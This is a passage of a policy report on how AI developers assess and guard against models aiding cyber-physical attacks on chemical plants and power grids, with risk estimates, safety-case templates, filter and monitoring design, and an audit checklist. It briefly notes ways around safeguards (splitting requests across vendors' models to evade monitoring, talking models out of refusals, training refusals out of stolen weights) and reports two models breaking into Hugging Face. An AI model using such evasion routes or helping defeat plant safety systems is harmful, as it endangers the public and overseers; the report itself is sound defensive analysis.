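| Ordinary fault | 0.1 | Operator, safety system, relief device | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 0.001 |
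| Attack on process and safety system | 0.01 | Relief device | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.1 |
| Same attack, tripled by AI | 0.03 | Relief device | 3 in 10,000 years | 0.3 |
| Attack at a plant with a second, independent mechanical safeguard | 0.01 | Two mechanical devices | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 0.001 |
| Attack by a route the relief device doesn't protect | 0.01 | None | 1 in 100 years | 10 |

The last two rows show how much the risk depends on mechanical safeguards. A second device that software can't reach brings the frequency back down to that of an ordinary accident. But a relief device gives no protection if the attacker opens a drain valve. Wright and colleagues suggest that a plant with varied safeguards may have some natural resilience to cyberattacks.

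#### Why the independence assumption fails

In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) trace the problem to the data link that often connects the safety system to the control system. The two systems usually have separate sensors, valves and power supplies, so one broken part is unlikely to disable both. But an attacker who takes over the control system can use the link to reach the safety system.

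Wright and colleagues found that all six methods they reviewed assume that safety controls work and that nobody can alter them. They add that engineers often discard scenarios that need several independent failures, because the combined probability is low. An attacker, however, can cause all of those failures at the same time.

Tantawy and colleagues calculated the effect for a chemical reactor, also assuming one successful attack per 100 years. If the designers ignore attacks, they can allow the safety system to fail at most once in 113 demands. If they account for a small chance that attackers compromise the safety system, the limit in their example becomes once in 500. If a direct attack on the safety system has more than about a 0.7 per cent chance of success, even perfectly reliable hardware cannot meet the safety target. The plant then needs better security or another kind of safeguard.

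#### How realistic are the numbers?

An attack rate of once per 100 years at each site is probably much too high for now. Across 1,000 sites, it would mean ten takeovers of both control and safety systems every year. Triton is the best-documented attempt at such a takeover, and it failed. If the 1,000 sites together had one takeover per decade, attacks would cause 0.001 releases a year, the same as ordinary faults. If AI tripled the number of attacks, that would add only 0.002 releases a year.

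Nobody has good data on the true rate of attacks. Tantawy and colleagues say that the rate of attacks from outside can't be estimated accurately, because it changes with politics and with how well known the company is. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports the largest one-year rise in industrial incidents that the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has recorded. Surveys like this don't establish the rate either, because an incident can be much less serious than a takeover of a safety system.

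The effect of AI is just as uncertain. A model that tripled break-ins to office networks would not triple toxic releases if most intruders still didn't know how to manipulate the reactor to cause one.

### How many people could a release kill?

The worst industrial release on record happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate and started a reaction that produced heat and pressure. The tank's refrigeration unit had no coolant. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare, which should have burned it, had been out of service for three months.

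The gas escaped through a relief valve, which keeps a tank from bursting but protects the neighbours only if it releases the gas somewhere safe. The 1 in 100 figure for the relief device in the worked example therefore holds only if the device leads to a working scrubber or flare. Scrubbers usually need pumps, which an attacker might be able to switch off.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Broughton gives 3,800 immediate deaths and up to 10,000 in the first few days. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* reports that official records list 5,295 deaths. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) puts the total over the following decades at more than 22,000 and says that more than 570,000 people were exposed to harmful levels of gas. Broughton's figures and Amnesty's exposure figure together imply that 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of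 those exposed died within days.

The money involved is a poor guide to the harm. India sought $3.3 billion from Union Carbide, the majority owner of the Bhopal plant, but settled for $470 million. Measured by that settlement, the disaster would not have reached a $1 billion threshold.

Bhopal combined an exceptionally toxic gas, a crowded neighbourhood of sleeping people and several broken safeguards. Most later accidents were much smaller:

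- In 2003 a gas well blowout near Chongqing, China, released hydrogen sulphide and killed 243 people.
- In 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, ruptured a chlorine tank car. Nine people died and hospitals admitted 75.
- Also in 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

In the Texas City accident, operators overfilled a tower while a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling. An intruder could create the same false reading, but the accident also depended on a badly designed vent and workers' trailers close to the tower.

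Many process hazards threaten mainly the people on site. For the reactor in *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy and colleagues list two or more deaths from an overflow and ten or more from an explosion. An attack that caused either would be a disaster for the plant, but could kill far fewer than 50 people.

#### Official worst-case modelling

The EPA requires American sites with large stocks of certain toxic chemicals to model a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the site generally has to assume that its largest vessel empties in ten minutes, in light wind and stable air. The site then calculates how far the gas would travel before it became too dilute to cause most people serious or lasting harm, draws a circle with that radius and counts the residents inside.

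The site may count passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, but not equipment that has to switch on. This makes the method quite suitable for estimating how severe an attack could be, because the equipment it excludes is mostly what an intruder could disable.

The number of residents in the circle overstates the likely deaths, because the wind carries the gas in one direction and many people can shelter indoors or leave. If 100,000 people live inside the circle and the cloud covers a 20-degree slice of it, about 5,600 are in its path. The release kills about 56 of them if 1 per cent die, as at Bhopal, and about six if 0.1 per cent die. Modest changes in the chemical, the weather or the warning time can therefore determine whether the same attack crosses a 50-death threshold.

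A developer can combine this with the release frequency. If one release in 20 killed more than 50 people and there were 0.1 releases a year, such an event would happen about once in 200 years. If the number of attacks tripled, it would happen about once in 67 years.

### What a blackout could cost

Blackouts can cause large losses without destroying much equipment. The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada affected about 50 million people, and estimates of its cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, who study public health, later estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Software failures contributed to it, but nobody attacked the grid.

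Weather can make an outage much deadlier. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of people lost power. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. These figures include harm that the cold would have caused even without the outages.

The best-known estimate for a cyberattack comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, malware damages 50 generators and triggers a blackout across part of the eastern United States. In a middle version, restoring 90 per cent of the power takes three weeks, direct losses reach about $130 billion, and the total economic loss over five years is $544 billion.

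Those losses depend on a long outage, which would be hard to cause. The attackers would have to damage many generators at once, probably when demand was high and reserves were low. A US government test in 2007 destroyed a generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it, but the researchers had switched off its protection. Dragos doubts that the method would work outside a controlled test. Grid operators can also bring in reserve power and often recover from an ordinary blackout within a day.

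In 2019 Edward Oughton and colleagues modelled a less extreme scenario, an attack like the one on Ukraine in 2015 but on the network that serves London and its surroundings. They estimated much lower losses, up to about £111 million a day. At that rate, the outage would have to last about a week to cost $1 billion.

### Has an attack on industrial controls killed anyone?

There is no well-documented public case in which investigators firmly attributed a death to an attack on industrial controls. However, 12 people were injured in 2008 when a teenager in Łódź, Poland, used a modified remote control to switch tram points. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a cyberattack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death, but that attack hit medical computer systems, not industrial equipment.

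*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 publicly known attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count includes attacks that stopped factories by disabling their office computers. The notable cases described in the report involve shutdowns, cancelled flights and ships running aground, but no deaths.

Small harms may have gone unrecognised. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says fewer than 10 per cent of industrial networks have monitoring. In 30 per cent of the incidents Dragos responded to in 2025, staff began with only a hunch that something was wrong, and usually nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Poor detection is a less convincing explanation for the absence of mass-casualty attacks, because an accident that kills 50 people normally leads to a long investigation.

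Even a perfect record would not rule out the rates in the worked example. If attacks caused 0.1 releases a year worldwide, the chance of seeing none in 15 years would be 22 per cent. At 0.3 a year, it would be about 1 per cent. The rarity of known takeovers of safety systems is therefore better evidence of low risk than the absence of a toxic release.

### Which attacks would reach the thresholds?

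The table compares real and modelled events with two severity levels used by OpenAI. The lower level, from its Frontier Governance Framework, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The higher level, from its Preparedness Framework, is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Event | Approximate harm | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 3,800 immediate deaths | Yes | Yes |
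| Chongqing gas well, 2003 | 243 deaths | Yes | Probably not |
| Texas City refinery, 2005 | 15 deaths; more than $1.5 billion | Yes, on losses | No |
| Graniteville chlorine leak, 2005 | 9 deaths; 75 hospital admissions | No | No |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 90 deaths in New York; $4–10 billion | Yes | No |
| Texas winter storm, 2021 | 246 deaths; $80–130 billion | Yes | No |
| *Business Blackout*, middle scenario | $544 billion | Yes | Yes |
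| Attacks on US water systems, 2026 | Lost pressure and flooding | No | No |

An attack would most plausibly reach the lower level by releasing a very toxic gas near homes, wrecking a large refinery or cutting power to a big region for days. Only a release close to Bhopal's scale or a blackout lasting weeks would probably reach the higher one. California's and New York's laws count serious injuries together with deaths, so a leak like Graniteville's could pass their minimum if most of its 75 hospital admissions counted as serious injuries, though it would still have to meet the laws' other conditions.

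Many serious attacks would fall short of both levels. The attack on the Israeli food plant destroyed compressors, and the reported shutdown of a British power plant lasted four days. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) describes an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets. That case also shows a limit of adding up sites as if attackers chose them separately, because a single attack on shared technology can hit hundreds of sites at once. The combined harm might then count as one incident.

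The dollar thresholds can also be misleading. Ginter and colleagues put the cost to the British economy of the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at $2.5 billion. The attack stopped production for more than a month, but it appears to have been ransomware. Unless the attackers reached the equipment that ran the factories, this was a business interruption, not a cyber-physical harm.

### Do plants fail safe?

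A sceptic can point out that real plants have coped well with attacks. The Triton malware caused a safe shutdown, and Ukrainian crews restored power by hand. In December 2025 attackers broke into more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Ginter and colleagues report that the power and heat stayed on, and that the generating sites were too small to endanger the grid even if all had stopped. Attacks on American controllers caused operational disruption and financial loss in only "a few cases", according to the US advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

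This is good evidence that most attacks will fall short of the thresholds, but weaker evidence about a skilled attacker who understands the plant. Fail-safe equipment moves to a safe position when it loses power or its signal, but that doesn't help if a working controller keeps sending plausible but dangerous commands. The plant's safe shutdown in the Triton attack also depended on the attackers' programming mistakes.

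An attack can also be gradual. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, describes how small changes to set points, alarms and maintenance could slowly use up a plant's safety margin without triggering a shutdown. He is writing about AI systems that run plants, but points out that the physical process responds in the same way whatever caused the disturbance. He recommends keeping the final safeguards out of the controller's reach.

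Recovery could be slower in future too. The attackers in Poland corrupted the built-in software of some control devices, possibly beyond repair. Ginter and colleagues warn that many plants rely on discontinued devices and keep only a few spares. If an attack ruined most of them, the plant might need weeks or months to install and test replacements. Waterfall, which co-published their report, sells protection against such attacks, but the shortage of old parts is a real problem for plants that keep equipment for 20 years.

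The sceptic's argument about recovery is much stronger for blackouts than for toxic releases. Most deaths and losses in a blackout build up over hours or days, so restoring power quickly prevents many of them. At Bhopal, thousands of people had inhaled the gas before anyone could organise a response.

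## Choosing an owner and writing the safety argument

An attack on a chemical plant could meet several companies' definitions of severe harm, yet neither a cyber team nor a CBRN team is clearly responsible for checking whether a model would help with one. Someone has to choose the tests, build the safeguards and advise on whether to release the model. A developer could give that work to the cyber team or the CBRN team, or set up a new domain for infrastructure. It could also appoint a reviewer who traces each harm from the cyber intrusion to the injury and makes sure every step has an owner.

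Senior managers would make the release decision under any of these arrangements, but they would hear different advice.

| Option | Who runs the tests | Who runs the safeguards | Who advises on release | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend cyber | Cyber team, with process engineers | Cyber team | Cyber team | An industrial test range and a few specialists |
| Extend CBRN | CBRN team, with control engineers | CBRN team | CBRN team | Specialists, and more blocked questions from the chemical industry |
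| Create an infrastructure domain | New team | New team, sharing filters with cyber | New team, against its own threshold | Staff, a threshold and a full set of tests |
| Review whole harm paths | Existing teams, each for its own steps | Existing teams | A reviewer with the power to delay release | Reviewers' time and some late releases |

### Extending the cyber domain

The case for making the cyber team the owner is that every cyber-physical attack requires an intrusion. If safeguards stop a model from helping with intrusions, the attacker never reaches the physical equipment. The cyber team also already has many of the tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers base their threat models on catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' techniques. MITRE publishes a separate edition for industrial control systems.

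An attacker with a stolen password finishes the intrusion before asking the model anything, so a cyber team that watches for hacking would see only ordinary engineering questions.

Supporters of a cyber owner can reply that the team should hire engineers and test for help with process knowledge too. That could work, but it gives up the original argument that testing for help with the intrusion would catch everything.

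The US government has tried something close to this option. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can volunteer to give the government early access to them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by August and that its tests are cybersecurity assessments. The order mentions protecting critical infrastructure, but because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it includes any industrial equipment.

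A cyber owner also needs contact with the people who run plants. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the administration's new AI task force have left out CISA, which experts think could hamper its work with infrastructure operators. A company's cyber team could have the same trouble if it never spoke to a plant engineer.

### Extending the CBRN domain

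A CBRN team knows how toxic a gas is and how it spreads, so it could judge the severity of a release better than a cyber team. The scope of the CBRN domain can also change. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* uses the term "CBRNE", which adds high-yield explosives to the usual four categories.

The main objection is that this would cover only some of the harm. A blackout involves no chemical, and an explosion can kill people without poisoning them. The CBRN team would have to pass those cases to the cyber team, and the two would again have to agree on the boundary between their jobs.

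A toxic release can kill people before anyone has time to respond, so it is worth covering even if other harms have to wait. This is a reasonable argument for a company that can make only one change. But it doesn't make weapons chemists the right people to test whether a beginner could defeat a safety controller, and stricter chemical filters would get in the way of many engineers.

### Creating an infrastructure domain

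Some organisations already list infrastructure as a separate field. In November 2024 the US government formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists critical infrastructure among the taskforce's fields, alongside cybersecurity, chemical and biological security, and radiological and nuclear security. The first members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

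NIST's announcement doesn't describe any infrastructure test, so the list may reflect what the taskforce intends to do more than what it has done. But taskforce members can see models that outsiders can't. The taskforce is part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and taskforce experts comment on the evaluations. A developer without process engineers could ask the taskforce for help.

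Anthropic treats attacks on critical infrastructure as a separate category in two documents, although its main risk policy has no threshold for them. In its published guidance on Claude's behaviour, Anthropic says Claude must never give serious uplift to attacks on critical infrastructure "or critical safety systems". That phrase fits a plant's safety instrumented system well. The guidance lists CBRN weapons and malicious code separately. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also has its own heading on compromising critical infrastructure. These rules apply to the model and to customers, but neither commits the company to measuring how much a model could help an attacker.

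A new domain would duplicate some of the cyber team's work and create new boundary disputes. For example, a power station is plainly critical infrastructure, but a food plant with a large refrigeration system may not be. The developer could avoid that dispute if it defined the domain by physical damage instead of industry. It could also save money by reusing the cyber team's results for the first two steps of an attack. But a full domain is a large commitment when nobody has measured how much process knowledge models give to beginners.

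### Reviewing whole harm paths

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies are "siloed by hazard category" and lack triggers for harms that cross categories. One example is a cyberattack that compromises a laboratory's biosafety measures. Such an attack closely resembles one on a chemical plant's safety system.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. For the test scenario, a developer might promise to close the attacker's accounts and warn the plant's operator, and the operator might promise to cut off remote access. The registry is mainly for responding after prevention fails, so it wouldn't assign anyone to test a model. But comparing the plans could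 reveal a step that everyone had assumed someone else would take.

A reviewer inside the company could do the same before release, but everyone might attend the review without anyone doing the work. Mengesha gives an economic reason to expect this: preparation benefits many people, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or pay for it. To prevent this, the reviewer would need one named owner for each step and the authority to delay a release until that owner had produced evidence.

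Most developers would probably do best to combine this review with a cyber owner. The cyber team would include process engineers and test the whole path, and a reviewer from outside the team would look for missing steps. If the tests showed that models gave beginners a lot of process knowledge, a separate infrastructure domain would be worth creating, because the safeguards would then have little to do with hacking.

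The people who set the standard also shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order on this point, because the order gives the NSA director a large part in both jobs. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors. A company could likewise ask outside engineers to check its cyber team's conclusions.

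### The 2024 template for cyber safety cases

Once the risk has an owner, that owner has to write down why the model is safe enough to release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to do this for cyber risk. Their template is an inability argument, which means it tries to show that a model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without any safeguards. It has four main parts:

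1. **The top claim.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. **Risk models.** Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. This attacker has up to $1,000, several weeks and little knowledge of cybersecurity.
3. **Proxy tasks.** These are tests that stand in for the real attack. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The pass mark is the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.
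4. **Evidence.** The developer reports the scores and shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, for example by giving it tools and extra training.

The developer then reasons through the list in reverse order. If the AI model can't bring a non-expert up to the apprentice's level on the puzzles, it can't give that person meaningful help with the real attack. The developer has to test only the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model that fails those won't manage anything harder.

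At each stage the developer also has to defend a side claim, for example that the puzzles are a good substitute for real attacks. The template also includes "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. One is that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly.

#### How well the template fits a plant

Goemans and colleagues define cyber risk as including injury and damage to property or the environment. Their top claim therefore covers a toxic release that starts with a hack. But the tasks in the worked example stop at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the evidence covers much less than the claim.

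Testing only the easiest attacks also works poorly here. This shortcut assumes that a model's abilities improve together, so a model that fails at a simple exploit will fail at everything harder. But a model might fail the exploit puzzles and still explain a plant's drawings well.

Another problem is that the template ranks attackers by their knowledge of cybersecurity. Its lowest rank is a novice with no technical skill, and its example is a disgruntled worker. But a disgruntled worker at a chemical plant might know exactly which valve matters. The lowest-ranked attacker could therefore know the most about the plant's process, and might need the model's help only with the computers.

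The template also sits inside a larger safety case that divides risk into domains, including cyber, CBRN and loss of control. The most important claim for the test scenario is a side claim in that larger case, that this division is adequate, meaning that the developer has identified all the major domains and the risks remain acceptable when added together. Goemans and colleagues leave this claim outside the scope of their paper, although they suggest supporting it with outside assessments and standard hazard analyses.

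#### How the template has aged

Goemans and colleagues based their template on inability because it was the simplest and best-understood argument at the time. That argument no longer works for the most capable models. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber, so it couldn't argue that Astra would be harmless without safeguards. The template also treated attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative and left them for later research, but in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

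An inability argument can still work for a small model or for one step of an attack. For instance, a developer might be able to show that a small model can't interpret a plant's drawings. For stronger models, Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives: the developer can argue that the model can't cause the harm with its safeguards in place (a control argument), or that it could but reliably won't (a trustworthiness argument).

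A safety argument should distinguish between a model that refuses to help cause harm and one that is unable to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts trained refusals in the same category as a lack of ability. But someone may be able to talk a model out of a refusal, or train the refusal out of stolen weights, and neither would be enough if the model lacked the ability. A developer that relies on refusals needs evidence from people who tried to get round them.

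Safety engineers have broader objections. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the template supports its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence, such as monitoring reports, but without an argument for why that evidence is enough. They also think AI safety cases focus too much on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash during testing. A developer taking this approach would consider attacks on plants when choosing training data and designing its monitoring, well before the final tests.

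Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people use a safety case to approve a decision they have already made. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, add that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company really understands. They want the person who approves a release to show that he or she can explain the argument, predict what would change it and identify the parts he or she doesn't understand. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

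### A safety argument for the test scenario

A short version of the argument could have one top claim and six supporting claims.

The top claim is that releasing the model doesn't unacceptably raise the chance that a person with no plant experience causes a toxic release at a chemical plant.

1. **The model gives little extra help with getting into the network.**
   - For the most capable models this depends on refusals, filters and monitoring.
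   - *Evidence:* attempts by outside testers to get this help from the model with its safeguards on.
2. **The model gives little extra help with reaching and commanding the controllers.**
   - It fails at these tasks, or its safeguards stop them.
   - *Evidence:* tests on industrial equipment that begin inside the control network.
3. **The model gives little extra help with understanding the process.**
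   - Textbooks explain the general chemistry about as well.
   - The model adds little when the person has the plant's own drawings, or its safeguards stop it from doing so.
   - *Evidence:* an experiment that compares beginners with and without the model on a fictional plant.
4. **The model gives little extra help with getting past the plant's protection.**
   - This includes the operator, the safety instrumented system and the mechanical devices.
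   - *Evidence:* attacks on a simulated plant that has all three.
5. **The model gives little extra help with making a release more harmful.**
   - *Evidence:* tests of what it adds to public information on toxicity and the spread of gas.
6. **The first five claims cover every important route, and the small increases are acceptable when combined.**
   - *Evidence:* a review by outside process engineers, with separate scenarios for an outsider, someone with a stolen password and an employee.

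The sixth claim is there because the steps multiply. Take a person who already has a password, and suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the controllers. If they do, they have a 2 per cent chance of working out how to cause a release, and then a 10 per cent chance of getting past the protection. Their overall chance of success is:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

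If the model raises only the middle figure, from 2 to 20 per cent, the overall chance becomes 1 in 100. The attack still usually fails, but the risk is ten times higher, and a test of hacking skill would not detect the increase.

#### Where each team relies on the other

Suppose the cyber team writes a case based on the 2024 template, and the CBRN team writes one based on tests for making weapons. The table shows how each case could address each step.

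| Step | Cyber case | CBRN case |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Tests it | Leaves it to cyber |
| Reaching the controllers | Tests it if the range includes industrial equipment | Leaves it to cyber |
| Understanding the process | Assumes that CBRN covers dangerous chemistry | Assumes that cyber covers plant controls |
| Getting past protection | Tests software flaws; assumes that CBRN covers chemical hazards | Assumes that cyber covers safety controllers |
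| Causing the toxic release | Counts the injuries as cyber harm, but leaves toxicity to CBRN | Tests knowledge of toxic agents, but assumes the attacker must first make or buy one |

The cyber team could honestly report that the safeguards stop the model from finding flaws for strangers, and the CBRN team could honestly report that the model doesn't help anyone make a nerve agent. Managers who read both reports might conclude that the test scenario was covered, although neither team had tested the third step or most of the fourth.

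If the test is missing, the developer would have to record the third claim as unsupported, and then either run the test or explain why the remaining claims are enough. A missing test doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since the model might add almost nothing to what a good textbook provides.

### Safeguards across domains

#### What the filters would catch

Cyber filters are likely to stop obvious hacking requests but miss ordinary engineering questions, and chemical filters mainly detect requests for help with weapons. Many requests are harder to judge, because engineers write scripts every day to read data from controllers, and even alarming questions can have good explanations. Someone who asks how far a chlorine cloud would travel may be preparing the worst-case study that American law requires of many plants, and someone who asks which safeguards would fail to stop an overheating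 reactor may be doing a routine hazard review. No developer appears to have published a test of how its filters handle such questions from an attacker.

Anthropic encourages Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. This reasoning favours answering a general question about reactor cooling, since nearly everyone who asks is a student or an engineer. It favours more caution when the user uploads one plant's control program and asks how to keep the plant's safety system from acting.

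Anthropic also tells Claude that it needn't behave as if it were the last line of defence, because the company and its business customers can have their own safeguards. This is sensible if another safeguard screens for the same misuse. If Claude answers a borderline engineering question because it expects a filter to catch attackers, but the filter checks only for malware and weapons chemistry, no safeguard has checked whether the engineering help could be misused.

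#### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring can find a pattern that no single message reveals. An account that asks about a control network on Monday, uploads a plant's drawings on Wednesday and asks about its relief system on Friday deserves a closer look. But if the cyber team sees only the first conversation and the CBRN team only the last, each may dismiss what it sees. The developer needs to collect both kinds of warning in one place.

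Sharing plant drawings with a chatbot is, on its own, weak evidence that a user plans harm. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved, and give troubleshooting at infrastructure companies as an example. An employee who pastes a control program into a chatbot may be breaking company rules without planning any harm.

Most alarms would therefore be false. Suppose a million accounts ask about plant engineering in a year and ten of them belong to attackers. A monitor that flagged nine of the ten, and only 0.1 per cent of the rest, would flag about 1,009 accounts, fewer than 1 in 100 of which would belong to an attacker. People could review that many accounts, but closing them all automatically would mostly shut out engineers.

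An attacker can also divide the work between different companies' models, as the Monterrey intruder did with Claude and OpenAI's models. Neither company would then see the whole pattern unless they shared warnings. A developer can't monitor someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, so a safety case for an open-weight model can't rely on monitoring.

#### Vetted access for defenders

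Developers can set stricter limits for the public if they give vetted users a less restricted version. Plant engineers and utilities need the less restricted version because they have to study attacks to prevent them. The White House order directs agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

It is less clear who should qualify. The order also provides for "trusted partners" with early access to new models. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing them, noting that the order sets no public ones. A developer should also publish criteria for its own programme. Small water utilities often depend on outside contractors, so a rule that admitted only large security teams would exclude many of the people who maintain exposed controllers.

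Approval for one kind of work shouldn't give access to every kind of help. A researcher who tests web browsers needs working exploits but doesn't need help with a safety controller. Vetted accounts are also worth stealing, and some insiders are attackers. The developer should therefore limit each organisation to the help it needs, keep records of sensitive use and be able to withdraw access quickly.

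#### Counting on the plant's own protection

A developer could argue that a model's help does little harm because a plant's safety system and relief valves would stop the attack. The developer should base this argument on the least protected plants that could cause severe harm, not on an average one, because protection varies between plants and an attacker using a public model can look for a poorly protected target.

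It can reasonably count mechanical devices that software can't switch off as protection, if it has evidence that such plants have and maintain them. It should give little credit to operators and safety controllers unless they have held up in tests against an intruder.

The plant's protection may also come to depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. If a plant used the same model to interpret its alarms that an attacker used to study the plant, a weakness in the model could both help the attacker's research and cause alarms to be misread, so the developer couldn't treat the alarms as independent protection.

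Plant operators have the opposite problem. Barrett and colleagues say that companies building on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers don't currently provide one. An operator might assume that the developer blocks dangerous requests, while the developer assumes that the plant can survive them. Sharing even a summary of the evidence would let each side check its assumption about the other.

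### A checklist for auditors

An auditor could apply the following checks to one version of a model. The auditor should see unpublished results where necessary, because a full description of a test could help an attacker.

| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Does a policy cover physical damage caused by an intrusion? | The exact wording, with its date, and a written statement of how the developer applies it to a chemical already on site |
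| Does every step of the attack have an owner? | A list with one name for each of the five steps, and proof that a reviewer can delay release |
| Do the scenarios include different attackers? | Written scenarios for an outsider, a person with a stolen password and an employee, reviewed by outside process engineers |
| Has the developer measured help with process knowledge? | Results from a fictional plant's drawings, compared with textbooks and older models, with refusals counted separately |
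| Do the tests reach a physical effect? | Records from a simulated process with a working safety system, and damage levels that the testers set in advance |
| Did the testers bring out the model's full ability? | Transcripts and settings from a version without safeguards, checked by someone outside the team |
| Do the filters recognise sabotage in engineering language? | Catch rates for such requests, and false-alarm rates for questions from real engineers |
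| Does monitoring combine cyber and chemical warnings? | An exercise in which testers spread the scenario over several conversations and accounts, with the time taken to notice and respond |
| Is vetted access limited? | Published criteria, a list of what each type of user can get, and a drill with a stolen account |
| Can the developer justify relying on the plant? | For each protection it counts, proof that the weakest relevant plants have it and that software can't disable it |
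| Does the person approving release understand the argument? | A recorded interview in which they explain the steps, say what would change their decision and name what they don't know |
| Will the developer update the case? | A list of events that reopen it, such as a new model version, a jailbreak or a real attack, and the date of the last review |

The auditor should distinguish a bad result from a missing one. If tests show that a model gives beginners a lot of help, the developer needs to strengthen the safeguards or hold back the release. If nobody has run the test, the developer needs to run it first. On published evidence alone, no developer would pass the checks on process knowledge or engineering language.
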